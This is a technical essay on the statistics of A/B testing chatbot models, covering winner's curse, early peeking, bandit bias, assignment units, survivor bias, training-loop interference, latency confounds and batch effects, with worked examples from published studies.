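Testing more variants raises the chance of a false alarm. Bakshy and Eckles note that experiments on one Facebook platform compared an average of 3.7 new conditions with a control. With four independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Nine variants allow 36 pairwise comparisons. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 36, which roughly doubles the number of episodes needed per variant.

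Luck also exaggerates the winner's lead. If nine variants were identical and each rate had a standard error of 1.9 points, the highest rate would still be about 5.6 points above the lowest on average. With a standard error of 0.97 points, the expected gap would be 2.9 points. The game's actual gap of 7.0 points is larger than either, but some of it is probably luck.

This exaggeration is called the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines one form of it as the difference between the selected variant's estimated result and its true result. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that the bias grows with the noise in the test and shrinks as the true effect gets larger.

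Slingshot's tests of its mental-health chatbot, which *SAGE* describes, show how large the bias can be. Over eight rounds, the company compared 19 candidate sets of instructions with the current ones and adopted the best of each round if it beat the control. The measured changes in next-day retention had an average standard error of 3.05%, but the researchers estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of only 1.88%. They therefore pulled each result towards the average of all the candidates:

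adjusted effect = average + b × (measured effect − average), where b = 1.88² ÷ (1.88² + SE²).

The average was +1.02%. The winner of the last round had a measured gain of 6.53% and an adjusted gain of 2.53%. Compounding the winners' measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%, while compounding their adjusted gains gives 13.2%. Only two of the eight rounds had a significant winner on their own.

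The 13.2% depends heavily on that average, which has a standard error of about 0.8 points with 19 candidates this noisy. If the true average were zero, the same calculation would give a total of about 7.6%. The paper's 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7% is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the average.

### Looking early and shifting traffic

Each time a team checks whether the difference is significant, it adds another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the overall chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. A dashboard that updates every hour makes this problem more likely, because the team can be tempted to stop the test as soon as it sees a significant difference.

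The team can fix the sample size in advance and wait, or it can use an "anytime-valid" test. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) defines this as a test that keeps the false-alarm rate below the chosen level no matter when the team stops. At any given sample size, such a test has a stricter threshold than a fixed-size test. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) extends the guarantee to many models, limiting the chance of even one false claim across all comparisons, however often the team checks the results. That method is for repeated runs on a fixed benchmark, so a live test would need a version that also handles repeat users.

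A bandit algorithm changes the traffic during the test, sending more users to whichever variant is ahead. This limits how many users get a bad model, but it biases the measured rates downward, as *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) explains.

For example, suppose a variant has a true continue rate of 72%, and its measured rate after 100 episodes is equally likely to be 76% or 68%. If it is 76%, the algorithm sends the variant another 900 episodes, and the measured rate settles at about 72.4%. If it is 68%, the algorithm drops the variant, and the measured rate stays at 68%. The average of the two outcomes is 70.2%, almost two points too low, because the algorithm collects more data only when the early estimate is too high.

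This bias is largest for the variants that lose traffic, so the leader's advantage tends to look too big. Ordinary confidence intervals are also unreliable here. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points to methods for calculating valid intervals from bandit data. A simpler option is to use the bandit to find a promising variant, then compare it with the control in a new test with fixed traffic shares.

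### Percentage lifts

Companies often report a percentage lift, which is the new version's result divided by the control's, minus 1. A rise from 72% to 73.3% is 1.3 percentage points but a lift of 1.8%. Both results have sampling error, so treating the control's as exact makes the lift's confidence interval too narrow, especially at its upper end, because the lift grows quickly if the control's true rate is lower than measured.

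Fieller's method deals with this by testing every possible ratio r. If T and C are the measured results for the test and control groups, a ratio belongs in the 95% interval if

(T − rC)² ≤ 1.96² × (SE_T² + r² SE_C²).

Suppose 15% of 400 test users return the next day, compared with 10% of 400 control users, a lift of 50%. Treating the control's 10% as exact gives an interval of 15% to 85% for the lift. Fieller's method, which allows for error in both groups, gives 4% to 125%. In simulations by Deng and colleagues, Fieller's method and simpler approximations that also allow for error in both groups all had close to 95% coverage once each group had 200 observations.

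Nie and colleagues use Fieller's method for Meta's AI characters and calculate variances from each user's total over the week, which also accounts for clustering. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement breadth and seven raised depth, but they were not the same seven. For each measure, only five versions had an interval entirely above zero. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8%, with an interval from 6.5% to 11.2%. Version 9 raised depth by 1.4%, but its interval ran from −3.0% to +6.0%, so the direction of the effect was uncertain even with a week of Meta's traffic.

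## Should models be assigned per message, per conversation or per user?

A company that plans to give everyone the same model should assign models per user, because that is the only option in which people in the test use one model all the time, as they would after launch. Assigning models per conversation ranks variants faster, but it measures only how one conversation affects the next decision to continue. Assigning them per message is mainly useful for comparing individual replies, or for a product that will keep mixing models after the test.

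The unit of assignment can change the result a lot. In an example below, the same two models differ by 10, 2.9 or 0.8 points, depending on the unit and on which episodes count.

### A new model for each message

Lu and colleagues call their randomly switching chatbot Blended. Before each reply, the system picks one of three models with equal probability. That model reads the whole conversation so far, including the other two models' replies.

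The live test assigned chatbots per user. One group talked to Blended throughout, and each of the other groups talked to a single model. Blended's retention therefore reflects its three models together, so we can't tell from it which one brought people back.

Chance decided which model wrote each reply, so an analyst could use the server logs to compare how often users answered each model's messages. Lu and colleagues don't report this comparison, and it would be hard to interpret. A conversation with six replies has only a 1 in 243 chance of coming entirely from one model, so the logs contain almost no evidence of how any of the models would do alone.

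The models also affect each other through the conversation history. Lu and colleagues think each model picks up strengths from the others' replies. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's models strongly copy the style of earlier messages. When they hid all emojis from the reward model in one experiment, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. A mixture could therefore make a bland model look better than it would alone and a good model look worse.

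Blended's success also suggests that the effect of a reply depends on the replies around it. Blended beat all three of its component models, but if each model's replies had the same effect in any context, the mixture should have scored between the best and the worst of them. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the paper gives the group size as 5,000 users in one place and at least 10,000 in another, and it labels the same results as day 20 and day 30.

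### A new model for each conversation

The role-playing game assigned a model per episode. Medical researchers use a similar design for conditions that come back, such as asthma attacks or sickle cell pain crises, by randomising the patient again at each new episode. *Re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings* (Kahan, White and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two effects that such a trial can estimate. The "added benefit" is the effect of having the treatment in this episode, whatever happened before, and the "policy benefit" is the effect of having it in every episode.

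The two differ if there is carryover, meaning that an earlier episode affects what happens after a later one. Kahan and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, which for a chatbot would be

chance of continuing = baseline + β × (variant A now) + γ × (variant A last time) + player's own enthusiasm.

Suppose variant A raises the chance of continuing by 4 points after its own episode (β) and by 2 points after the next one (γ), perhaps because the player is still in a good mood. Per-episode assignment measures only the 4 points. Carryover doesn't distort this estimate, because random assignment gives every variant the same mix of previous episodes. But a player who always had variant A would gain 6 points from the second episode on.

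Carryover can also be negative. A model that tells the same few jokes might raise the continue rate by 4 points the first time and lower it by 5 after the next episode. Per-episode assignment would favour this model, even though users who always got it would be more likely to leave.

The test by Shuster and colleagues gave players of the role-playing game little chance to get tired of any particular model. With nine equally likely variants, a player would meet the same one about once in nine episodes, and the average player played only about three. This is a concern because crowdworkers found the larger model repetitive after just one conversation.

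Developers of health apps have thought about these issues in more detail. In a micro-randomised trial, the app re-randomises each person at many decision points, such as each time it could send a reminder. The effect usually estimated is called a causal excursion effect. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes it as the effect of following the trial's normal schedule up to some point and then deviating from it once.

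Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, extend the method to several variants and a yes-or-no outcome, which is what a continue rate needs. In its simplest form, their effect is

log [ P(continue | variant A) ÷ P(continue | variant B) ],

averaged over the histories that the trial's own random assignments produce. They stress that this doesn't compare always having A with always having B. It also covers only the moments when a person is available. In a chatbot test, that means people who haven't left yet.

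*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) shows how the design can be used with few people. For five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students practised with simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities, which differed in whether they included AI feedback and whether they asked about the whole session or particular replies. Students did this a median of 7 times each (range 1 to 14).

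The students rated AI feedback with questions about particular replies as the most useful, at 5.90 out of 7. General questions without feedback scored 4.61, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.29 to 2.29. However, students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, so the result could be misleading if some activities made dissatisfied students less likely to give a rating.

Louie and colleagues also looked for an effect on the next session. After the activity they rated highest, students made less use of strong questions, one of the four skills measured. With four skills and three activities to compare against the baseline, one such result could easily be due to chance. But measuring the effect on the next session is a good idea for chatbots too, since a conversation that people enjoy may still make the next one worse.

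*Independence estimators for re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings* explains that the same person can be randomised again only after the follow-up from their previous assignment has finished. A continue rate meets this requirement because the user decides whether to continue before starting another episode. Day-7 retention doesn't, because the user may have used several other variants by then.

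A compromise is to assign each user a variant anew each day. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) finds that in longer tests this gives more precise results than keeping each user on one variant, because individual differences average out. In its example, the advantage appears after 11 days. Before that, keeping users on one variant is more precise, because the analyst can adjust for what each user did before the test. Daily switching can't detect effects that build up over time, and users may notice that the chatbot has changed overnight.

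### Who is left to be counted

Suppose half of all players are enthusiasts, who continue 90% of the time under any model. The other half are casual players, who continue 50% of the time under model A and 30% under model B. There is no carryover, and nobody prefers B. The table shows the continue rates when each player keeps one model and when the server picks A or B at random, with equal odds, for each episode.

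| After episode | A, one model per player | B, one model per player | A, fresh draw | B, fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 75.7% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 71.5% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 84.0% | 83.4% | 80.1% |
| All episodes | 83.3% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

When players keep one model, B has the higher continue rate after the third episode because it has already driven away most of the casual players. At the start of that episode, enthusiasts make up 90% of the players left with B but only 76% of those left with A. This is survivor bias, which arises when a comparison includes only the people who remain and the variants have affected who remains. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but doesn't stop them from diverging as people leave.

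If the server randomly picks A or B again for each episode, A stays ahead throughout. The players who reach the third episode are still a selected group, but the server splits that group randomly between A and B.

The three overall comparisons answer different questions:

- **70% and 60%** are the chances that a new player continues after one conversation. Everyone counts once, so the gap of 10 points is the average effect on a player.
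- **83.3% and 82.5%** show how much people would play if everyone had the same model. By the formula 1/(1 − c), players average 6.0 episodes with A and 5.7 with B, so A increases total play by 5%.
- **84.3% and 81.4%** show how much the model matters in a typical episode of a test that mixes the two. Casual players supply 14.3% of the episodes, and the model changes their chance of continuing by 20 points, which gives the gap of 2.9 points.

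Enthusiasts supply most of the episodes in both pooled comparisons. Their share is 86% when the server makes fresh draws. When players keep one model, it is 83% for A and 88% for B. The gap between the two models' pooled continue rates then shrinks to 0.8 points, which understates A's advantage, because A keeps more casual players and their later episodes lower its average.

As in the role-playing game, rates from fresh draws forecast total play poorly. Putting 84.3% and 81.4% into the formula gives 6.4 and 5.4 episodes, a gain of 18%, when the true gain is 5%. The first-episode rates would give a gain of 33%.

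The fresh-draw gap also depends on the mix of models in the pool, as Lin and Qian's definition implies. With the same models and players, if the server picked A for 90% of episodes, casual players would stay longer and the gap would be 3.2 points. If it picked A for 10%, the gap would be 2.6 points.

Survivor bias can look like carryover. With fresh draws, among players who reach a second episode, 72.1% of those who had A first continue after it, compared with 77.5% of those who had B first. This gap arises only because more casual players continued after A, not because A made the next conversation worse. A fairer comparison includes everyone who started. Of those players, 50.5% who had A first reach a third episode, compared with 46.5% who had B first. This comparison measures the total effect of the first conversation, but not how much of that effect is carryover.

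### Counting players instead of episodes

A team may not want its most frequent users to decide which model wins. Kahan and colleagues show how much the weighting can matter with an example in which half of patients have one episode and half have two. Counting patients gives each group half the weight, while counting episodes gives the patients with two episodes two thirds of it.

Calculating a continue rate for each player and averaging these rates can give too low a figure, because a player who leaves after one episode has a personal rate of 0%, however likely they were to continue. Casual players in the fresh-draw example have a 40% chance of continuing on average, but their personal rates average only 23%. Kahan and colleagues assume that the treatment doesn't affect how many episodes people have, so their formulas don't automatically apply to a measure of whether people have another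 episode.

Using only each player's first episode avoids the problem, but it discards about two thirds of the data in a game like Shuster and colleagues' and doesn't measure how experienced players behave. Teams could report the first-episode rate next to the pooled one, since a large gap between the two comparisons would suggest that the model matters mainly to casual users.

Frequent users are also more likely to enter the test. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half the days. A one-day test includes about 150 people, and two thirds of them are daily visitors.

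A longer test includes more light users, but the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of days. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, people's daily chances of visiting are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With that population, a 14-day test overstates the average effect per user by about 7%, and a 7-day test by about 14%. They propose a correction that combines the estimate from the whole test, h(k), with one from a test a day shorter, h(k − 1):

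corrected effect = k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1).

To reduce noise, the method leaves out each day in turn and averages the results. In the 14-day simulation, where the true effect was 0.333, this cut the bias from 0.022 to about −0.002. The method assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit, but a better chatbot might well bring people back more often, which is what a team measuring return visits hopes for.

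A percentage lift avoids much of this problem. Missing the light users raises the average in both groups by the same factor, which cancels when the team divides one average by the other. Again, this works only if both versions attract the same people into the test.

### Staying with one model

Per-user assignment lets effects build up. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) separates the immediate effect of a new version from "user learning", the change in that effect as people get used to the version. People may enjoy something because it is new and then lose interest, or they may need time to appreciate it. An analyst can see these changes only if users stay with the same version.

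Chai's tests assign models per user. Irvine and colleagues included both new and existing users in their short tests, but only new users in their thirty-day retention tests. Existing users have already stayed with an earlier model and formed habits with it, so new users give a cleaner comparison. People could still switch between characters during the thirty days, since only the underlying model stayed fixed.

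Sometimes a single user is still too small a unit. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that people covered by the same business contract need the same product features, so the experiment has to randomise whole companies.

Even a month may be too short to settle the ranking. Lu and colleagues describe how each chatbot's retention on day k compares with a baseline model's by fitting

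log(retention ratio) = a + b log k.

Here a is the early advantage and b shows how the advantage changes over time. Blended had a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. Vicuna, one of its three component models, started worse, with a = −0.4, but kept its users better, with b = 0.9. The paper estimates that Vicuna would need about a year to catch up, but the two lines cross where log k = 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, which is day 32 with base-10 logarithms and day 4 or 5 with natural ones. Rounding in the published figures could push the crossing to about day 215 at the latest. If the logarithms are base 10, Vicuna might have overtaken Blended just after the test ended.

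### Meta's two measures

Meta's week-long tests also assign models per user. Each group usually gets 10% of traffic, a compromise between developing quickly, limiting the risk of giving people a bad model, and having enough statistical power.

Meta's two main measures are breadth, which averages over everyone in the group, and depth, which averages only over active users. Depth can therefore fall when a model does better. Suppose each group has 100 users. With the old model, 50 users chat for 20 minutes each, so depth is 20 minutes. With the new model, 50 users chat for 20 minutes each and another 10 chat for 5 minutes each. Depth falls to 1,050 ÷ 60 = 17.5 minutes, a drop of 12.5%, although nobody uses the product less.

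The reverse is more worrying, since a model that drove away those 10 light users would raise depth from 17.5 to 20 minutes, which the report would show as a 14% improvement. This is survivor bias again, because the model affects who counts as active.

The solution is to divide by everyone assigned to the group:

activity per assigned user = depth × (active users ÷ all users).

In the example, this rises from 10 to 10.5 minutes with the new model. Breadth can't be used for this purpose, because it measures how regularly people use the product, not how much. The calculation requires the share of active users, which Nie and colleagues don't report.

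This makes some of Meta's results hard to rank. Version 13 raised breadth by 2.1% and depth by 19.4%, while version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. Version 14 may have attracted more light users, which would hold down its depth, or version 13 may have led the same people to have longer conversations. The share of users who were active at all would help distinguish these explanations. Meta also tested the two versions against different baselines in different weeks.

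### When variants learn from each other's users

Per-user assignment still assumes that one person's variant doesn't affect anyone else. This assumption can fail if the models keep training on all users' conversations during the test.

In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) gives the example of a video platform testing a ranking formula that favours long videos. Users assigned to the new formula see more long videos, and the platform adds their behaviour to the shared training data. This changes the predictions that both formulas rely on, so the control group no longer shows what would happen without the new formula. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this problem "symbiosis bias".

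Suppose a new variant tries more unusual replies, which lowers its continue rate by 1 point but produces better training data. Compared with training only on the old variant's conversations, training only on the new variant's would raise the rate by 4 points, and training on an equal mix would raise it by 2. In a 50:50 test with shared data, both variants gain 2 points, so the new one looks 1 point worse. The test would lead the company to reject the new variant, even though the rate would be 3 points higher if everyone had it than if everyone had the old one.

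Brennan and colleagues found signs of this in a large recommendation system. The company had assigned an algorithm that promoted recent content to some countries and not others. Among the countries without it, those whose content overlapped more with the treated countries' content had more engagement with the promoted content. Data from the new algorithm's users had apparently changed what people in the other countries saw.

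One remedy is to train each variant only on its own users' data, but this leaves less data for each. If one variant has 10% of users and the other has 90%, the smaller one is at a serious disadvantage. To avoid this, Brennan and colleagues describe comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. Meta usually splits users this way, though Nie and colleagues don't describe training the two versions on separate data.

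Si's alternative is to train both variants on all the data, giving more weight to the examples each is likely to produce. In a 50:50 test, if the new variant produces 80% of one kind of example, each example of that kind gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 when training the new variant and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 when training the old one. Brennan and colleagues object that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

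Freezing the models during the test is simpler. Shuster and colleagues retrained theirs between rounds, so the second-round continue rates don't have this problem, provided the models stayed fixed within the round. But they trained the third-round models on the pooled conversations of all the second-round variants, so the continue rates show which variant players preferred, but not which one produced the most useful training data.

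The conversations a variant generates could matter a good deal for training its successor. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one using prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other using prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the model trained with the newer prompts had 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth. A variant that loses a week-long comparison could therefore still be worth running for the conversations it generates. Testing this would take a separate experiment that trains a different successor from each variant's conversations.

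## What besides the model changes how often people continue?

After launching the role-playing game, Shuster and colleagues changed the menu at the end of an episode to offer three ways to continue instead of one. With the same model, the continue rate rose by 3.3 ± 1.6 percentage points. That is as large as the biggest model effect in the study, a 3.2-point drop from using the larger model.

The size of this gain is uncertain. If the 1.6 is one standard error, as the figures for the model effects seem to be, the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 6.4 points. The researchers also seem to have compared rates before and after the change rather than comparing two groups of players at the same time, so something else may have caused part of the rise.

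### Stars, badges and the leaderboard

In the game, a player who collects 11 stars in one episode earns a badge, and one who collects 16 earns two. Each badge represents a character, which gives players a reason to try every role.

Shuster and colleagues added stars, badges and a leaderboard to motivate people to keep playing, but they didn't measure the separate effect of each. They considered a full study of game design outside the scope of their work. So it isn't clear how much of a 70% continue rate comes from enjoying the conversation and how much from wanting another badge.

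The stars might even raise continue rates more for some models than for others. If a model stays on topic, players may find it easier to write a reply that fits, so they would collect more stars and might continue for that reason. The model would lose this advantage in an app without stars.

### Features that every variant shares

All the models in the game had the same menu and rewards. When models are tested at the same time, a feature they share raises all their continue rates, so most of its effect cancels out in the difference between those rates.

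But the difference can shrink as the rates approach 100%. Suppose variant A has a continue rate of 75% and variant B has 70%. Then a new menu keeps a fifth of the people who would have left. A's rate rises to 80% and B's to 76%, so the gap falls from 5 points to 4, and the team needs about a third more episodes to detect it.

The model still matters as much for total play. By the formula 1/(1 − c), A produces 20% more episodes per player than B both before and after the change. The ratio of the shares who leave also stays the same, at 25 to 30 before the change and 20 to 24 after it. When two products have different features, this ratio may therefore be easier to compare than the difference in continue rates.

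A feature shared by all variants can also raise the continue rate of one more than another. The option to start again with new characters probably appeals most to players who are bored with their current ones. If so, it keeps more players after a repetitive model than after a lively one, which makes the two models' continue rates look more alike.

### Waiting for a slower model

Waiting time doesn't cancel out when variants are compared, because it usually differs between them. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) measured how long two models took to start replying in a chat tool for researchers. The median wait ranged from 0.55 to 2.04 seconds when the text appeared as the model wrote it, and in the slowest condition one reply in twenty took over 20 seconds. The wait depended mainly on the model and the company hosting it, not on how many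 people were chatting.

Irvine and colleagues added a delay to the replies of Chai's chatbot. One extra second reduced mean conversation length by 3.01%, and two seconds reduced it by 6.10%.

These losses can outweigh an improvement in the replies. Suppose a larger model would make conversations 5% longer if it were as fast as the smaller one, but it takes two seconds longer to reply. Its conversations will be about 1.05 × 0.939 = 0.986 times as long as the smaller model's, so a team that ignores the delay will conclude that the larger model writes worse replies.

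Chai faced a similar trade-off. Its system generates four candidate replies and uses a reward model to choose one. Generating eight made conversations 6.90 ± 1.32% longer but doubled the computing cost. Another two seconds of waiting would cancel almost all of that gain. The researchers kept four as a compromise between quality, cost and speed.

Repetition, which the crowdworkers complained about, is a likelier explanation than delay for the larger model's loss in the role-playing game. Shuster and colleagues don't report response times, but the larger model had about 11% fewer episodes per player. If delay had the same proportional effect as at Chai, each reply would have had to take nearly four seconds longer to cause that difference, which seems a lot for a model that only picks a message from a list.

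Delay could have produced Chai's figures without annoying people. Suppose users chat for a fixed amount of time, and each exchange normally takes 31 seconds. One extra second per exchange means they send 1/32, or 3.1%, fewer messages, and two extra seconds mean 2/33, or 6.1%, fewer. These are almost exactly the losses that Chai measured. Comparing minutes spent as well as messages sent would help show whether people left earlier or just had time for fewer exchanges.

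### What newer latency experiments found

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied whether people ask a second question. Their main data came from 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and compare the answers. Simply comparing fast and slow answers would be misleading, because difficult questions tend to get longer answers, which take more time to write.

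The researchers first adjusted each answer's time for its length, the amount of reasoning and the model's usual speed. They then predicted each answer's delay from how slow the same model was for other visitors that day, so that the predicted differences in delay came from congestion and not from the question. This method is valid only if a model's busy days don't bring it different visitors or questions, and if congestion affects people only by making them wait.

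Doubling the wait lowered the share of people who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. The estimate based only on congestion was similar, but its 95% interval ran from almost zero to 2.7 points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Typical waits of 10 to 40 seconds made little difference. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the share fell by 3.6 points.

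The pattern was different in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that gave people free access to ChatGPT. Across 4.4 million replies, the median wait was only 6 seconds. Users were 2.2 points less likely to continue after the slowest tenth of replies than after the fastest, and 1.4 points of that drop occurred between the fastest and second-fastest tenths. However, the congestion method found a clear effect for the older GPT-3.5 models but not for GPT-4 and later ones. A team therefore can't safely use another product's estimate of how much each second of delay lowers the continue rate.

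Laboratory experiments control the delay directly, but they may not give people a realistic chance to leave. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each reply. The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts they sent. But participants had to finish three tasks to get paid, so the experiment couldn't show whether impatient users would have given up.

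Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). Some said they took the delay as a sign the AI was thinking. But *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that longer delays made people less willing to talk to an animated character again. People may expect a writing assistant to pause but find the same pause awkward in something closer to a spoken conversation.

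The way text appears can affect how people vote on it. For some repeated questions, compar:IA randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one almost instantly. Chen and colleagues found that the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Instant display had no detectable effect on whether visitors asked another question, but few people continued after these short questions anyway.

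### When delay is part of the product

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests that users may prefer a quick answer to a better one. ChatGPT initially used a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower, more capable one. The Decoder cites an unnamed source who said the router reduced the number of daily users, and the article's summary attributes the drop to slow replies. About four months after launch, OpenAI removed the router for users on the free and $5 plans and gave them the fast model by default. The account doesn't describe a controlled test, so other problems with the launch may have contributed.

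Whether to remove the effect of delay depends on what the company is deciding. If it plans to run the larger model on its current servers, users will have to wait, so the test should include the delay. If it wants to know which model writes better replies, or expects faster hardware soon, delay is a confound.

Even a test of the whole product needs realistic delays. A variant with 10% of traffic may run on lightly loaded servers and reply faster than it would if everyone used it.

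### Images, opening questions, reminders and limits

Image generation is another feature that one variant may have and another may lack. Nie and colleagues report that letting users ask Meta's AI characters for pictures raised engagement breadth by 1.7% over a text-only baseline in a week-long test. They don't say whether the baseline was otherwise the same model. The next version could also send pictures without being asked, and breadth rose by another 2.1%. Meta made other improvements in that version, so the test can't show how much of the second gain came from images.

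Suggested opening questions affect who starts a conversation in the first place. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents*, describe a system at ByteDance that writes suggestions based on a user's earlier conversations. About 20% of the people who opened the company's chatbot left without starting a conversation. In a live test lasting over a month, the new system produced these gains over the existing one, which already suggested questions:

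| Measure | Relative increase |
|---|---|
| Suggestions clicked | 9.4% |
| Days active per user | 0.18% |
| Conversations per user | 0.16% |
| Share of users who start a conversation | 0.13% |

The abstract gives the first two figures as 94.25% and 1.84%, but the results section gives them in parts per thousand, so the true increases are a tenth as large. Most of the extra clicks must have come from people who would have started a conversation anyway. About 80% already started one, so a relative increase of 0.13% means only one more person per thousand.

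Reminders mainly affect slower measures, such as retention. A notification the next morning can bring someone back that day, but it can't change whether they started another episode the night before. If all users get the same reminders, the effect should mostly cancel out when variants are compared. But if each variant writes its own reminders, one could have higher retention because of its notifications, even if its conversations were no better.

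Usage limits can make a popular model look bad. The Stack reported in August 2025 that OpenAI brought back older models after a strong reaction to GPT-5, which had launched with tighter limits. According to The Decoder, paying users could initially make far fewer reasoning requests than before. The reaction therefore doesn't show how people would have felt about GPT-5 under the old limits.

Suppose users would continue 75% of the time with an expensive model and 70% with a cheap one, but only the expensive model has a limit of five episodes. Its users average 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ = 3.05 episodes. If the team counts everyone who reaches the limit as having left, the expensive model's continue rate is 1 − 1/3.05, or 67%, which is lower than the cheap model's 70%. Giving both models the same limit restores the right order, but the gap is only 3.3 points instead of 5. The team can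 recover the original rates by leaving out episodes after which users weren't allowed to continue.

### Separating the causes

One way to separate delay from the quality of the replies is to slow the faster model down. With three randomly assigned groups, a team can measure both effects. For example:

| Group | Continue rate |
|---|---|
| Small model, normal speed | 72% |
| Small model, slowed to match the large one | 69% |
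| Large model | 71% |

The large model's replies raise the continue rate by 2 points at equal speed, but the longer wait lowers it by 3, so the large model's rate is 1 point lower overall. If the company can make the large model faster, it may be the better choice.

To match delays, it would be better to draw each one from the large model's recorded times for replies of similar length than to add the same number of seconds to every reply, because long replies take longer to write. Tan and colleagues held back each reply until its assigned time and then displayed the text at a fixed speed. But they couldn't speed up replies that were already late, and they excluded 63 of 309 participants because their typical wait was more than 20% too long. Excluding users this way in a live test could undo the random assignment, because the slower model would probably lose more of them.

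A factorial test varies two things at once and includes every combination. With models A and B, and a feature that is either off (0) or on (1), there are four groups. If A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁ are their continue rates, then

effect of the model = ½[(B₀ − A₀) + (B₁ − A₁)]

effect of the feature = ½[(A₁ − A₀) + (B₁ − B₀)]

interaction = (B₁ − A₁) − (B₀ − A₀).

The interaction measures how much the feature changes the difference between the models. If it is zero, the feature shifts both models' rates equally.

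Irvine and colleagues ran a test of this kind with two chatbots, with and without a reward model to choose the replies. These are the changes in mean conversation length compared with Chai's own chatbot alone:

| Chatbot | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's own | baseline | +36.87 ± 2.89% |
| Pygmalion | +16.40 ± 2.71% | +54.33 ± 3.08% |

Adding the two separate gains predicts a combined gain of 53.3%, close to the measured 54.3%. The researchers concluded that the reward model's benefit carries over from one chatbot to the other. But the difference between the measured and predicted gains is about 1 ± 5 points, treating the errors as independent, so the reward model could still help one chatbot somewhat more. Multiplying the gains predicts 59.3%, which is also within the margin of error.

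In a factorial test, detecting an interaction takes four times as many episodes as detecting a main effect of the same size. Every episode contributes to both main effects, so detecting a 3.3-point effect of the model or the feature takes about 5,800 episodes in total, the same as an ordinary test of two variants. Detecting a 3.3-point interaction takes about 23,000.

A team could assign the model per episode and the leaderboard per player, and cluster by player when estimating the leaderboard's effect. A server can choose a new model for each episode without players noticing, but a leaderboard that keeps appearing and disappearing would confuse them.

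## Can continue rates from different weeks be compared?

Continue rates from different weeks can't be compared directly. The same model can have a continue rate of 70% in one week and 74% in another because the users, the season or the product changed in between. A change that shifts the rates of all the models live at the time is a batch effect. A team can still compare models from different batches if another model was live in both, but the result is less precise and relies on an assumption that may be false.

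### What changes between batches

Advertising can change the mix of users. Players of the role-playing game came mostly through Facebook ads, so a new campaign could have brought in a different kind of player. Suppose enthusiasts continue 90% of the time and casual players 50%. If a campaign raises the share of enthusiasts among new players from 50% to 60%, the continue rate after the first episode rises from 70% to 74%. This 4-point increase is larger than the 3.2-point effect of model size.

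The time of day matters too. *A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations* (2021) describes a website test in which the click-through rate rose and fell strongly within each day. A twelve-hour test that starts in the morning therefore isn't comparable with one that starts in the evening. Most of the tests in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* ran for at least seven days, partly to reduce the influence of particular days of the week. Whole weeks are best, since a ten-day test counts three days of the week twice.

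The product also changes, as when extra menu options raised the game's continue rate. The conversations can change quickly too. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two replies Meta's annotators would prefer. A version trained on data up to September 2024 was right 72.5% of the time on September's data but 57.2% of the time on October's, where guessing would give 50%.

### How three teams responded

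Shuster and colleagues compared models only within a batch. The second round included both the retrained models and models trained only on crowdworkers' conversations, so the researchers could measure the benefit of retraining by comparing old and new training data in the same batch.

Irvine and colleagues put three separate tests of Chai's chatbot on one graph, reporting only gains over a concurrent baseline, the chatbot without a reward model. Training the reward model on ten times as much data added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. However, the reward model's input format also changed between tests, which added about 14 points, so the researchers fitted that jump separately.

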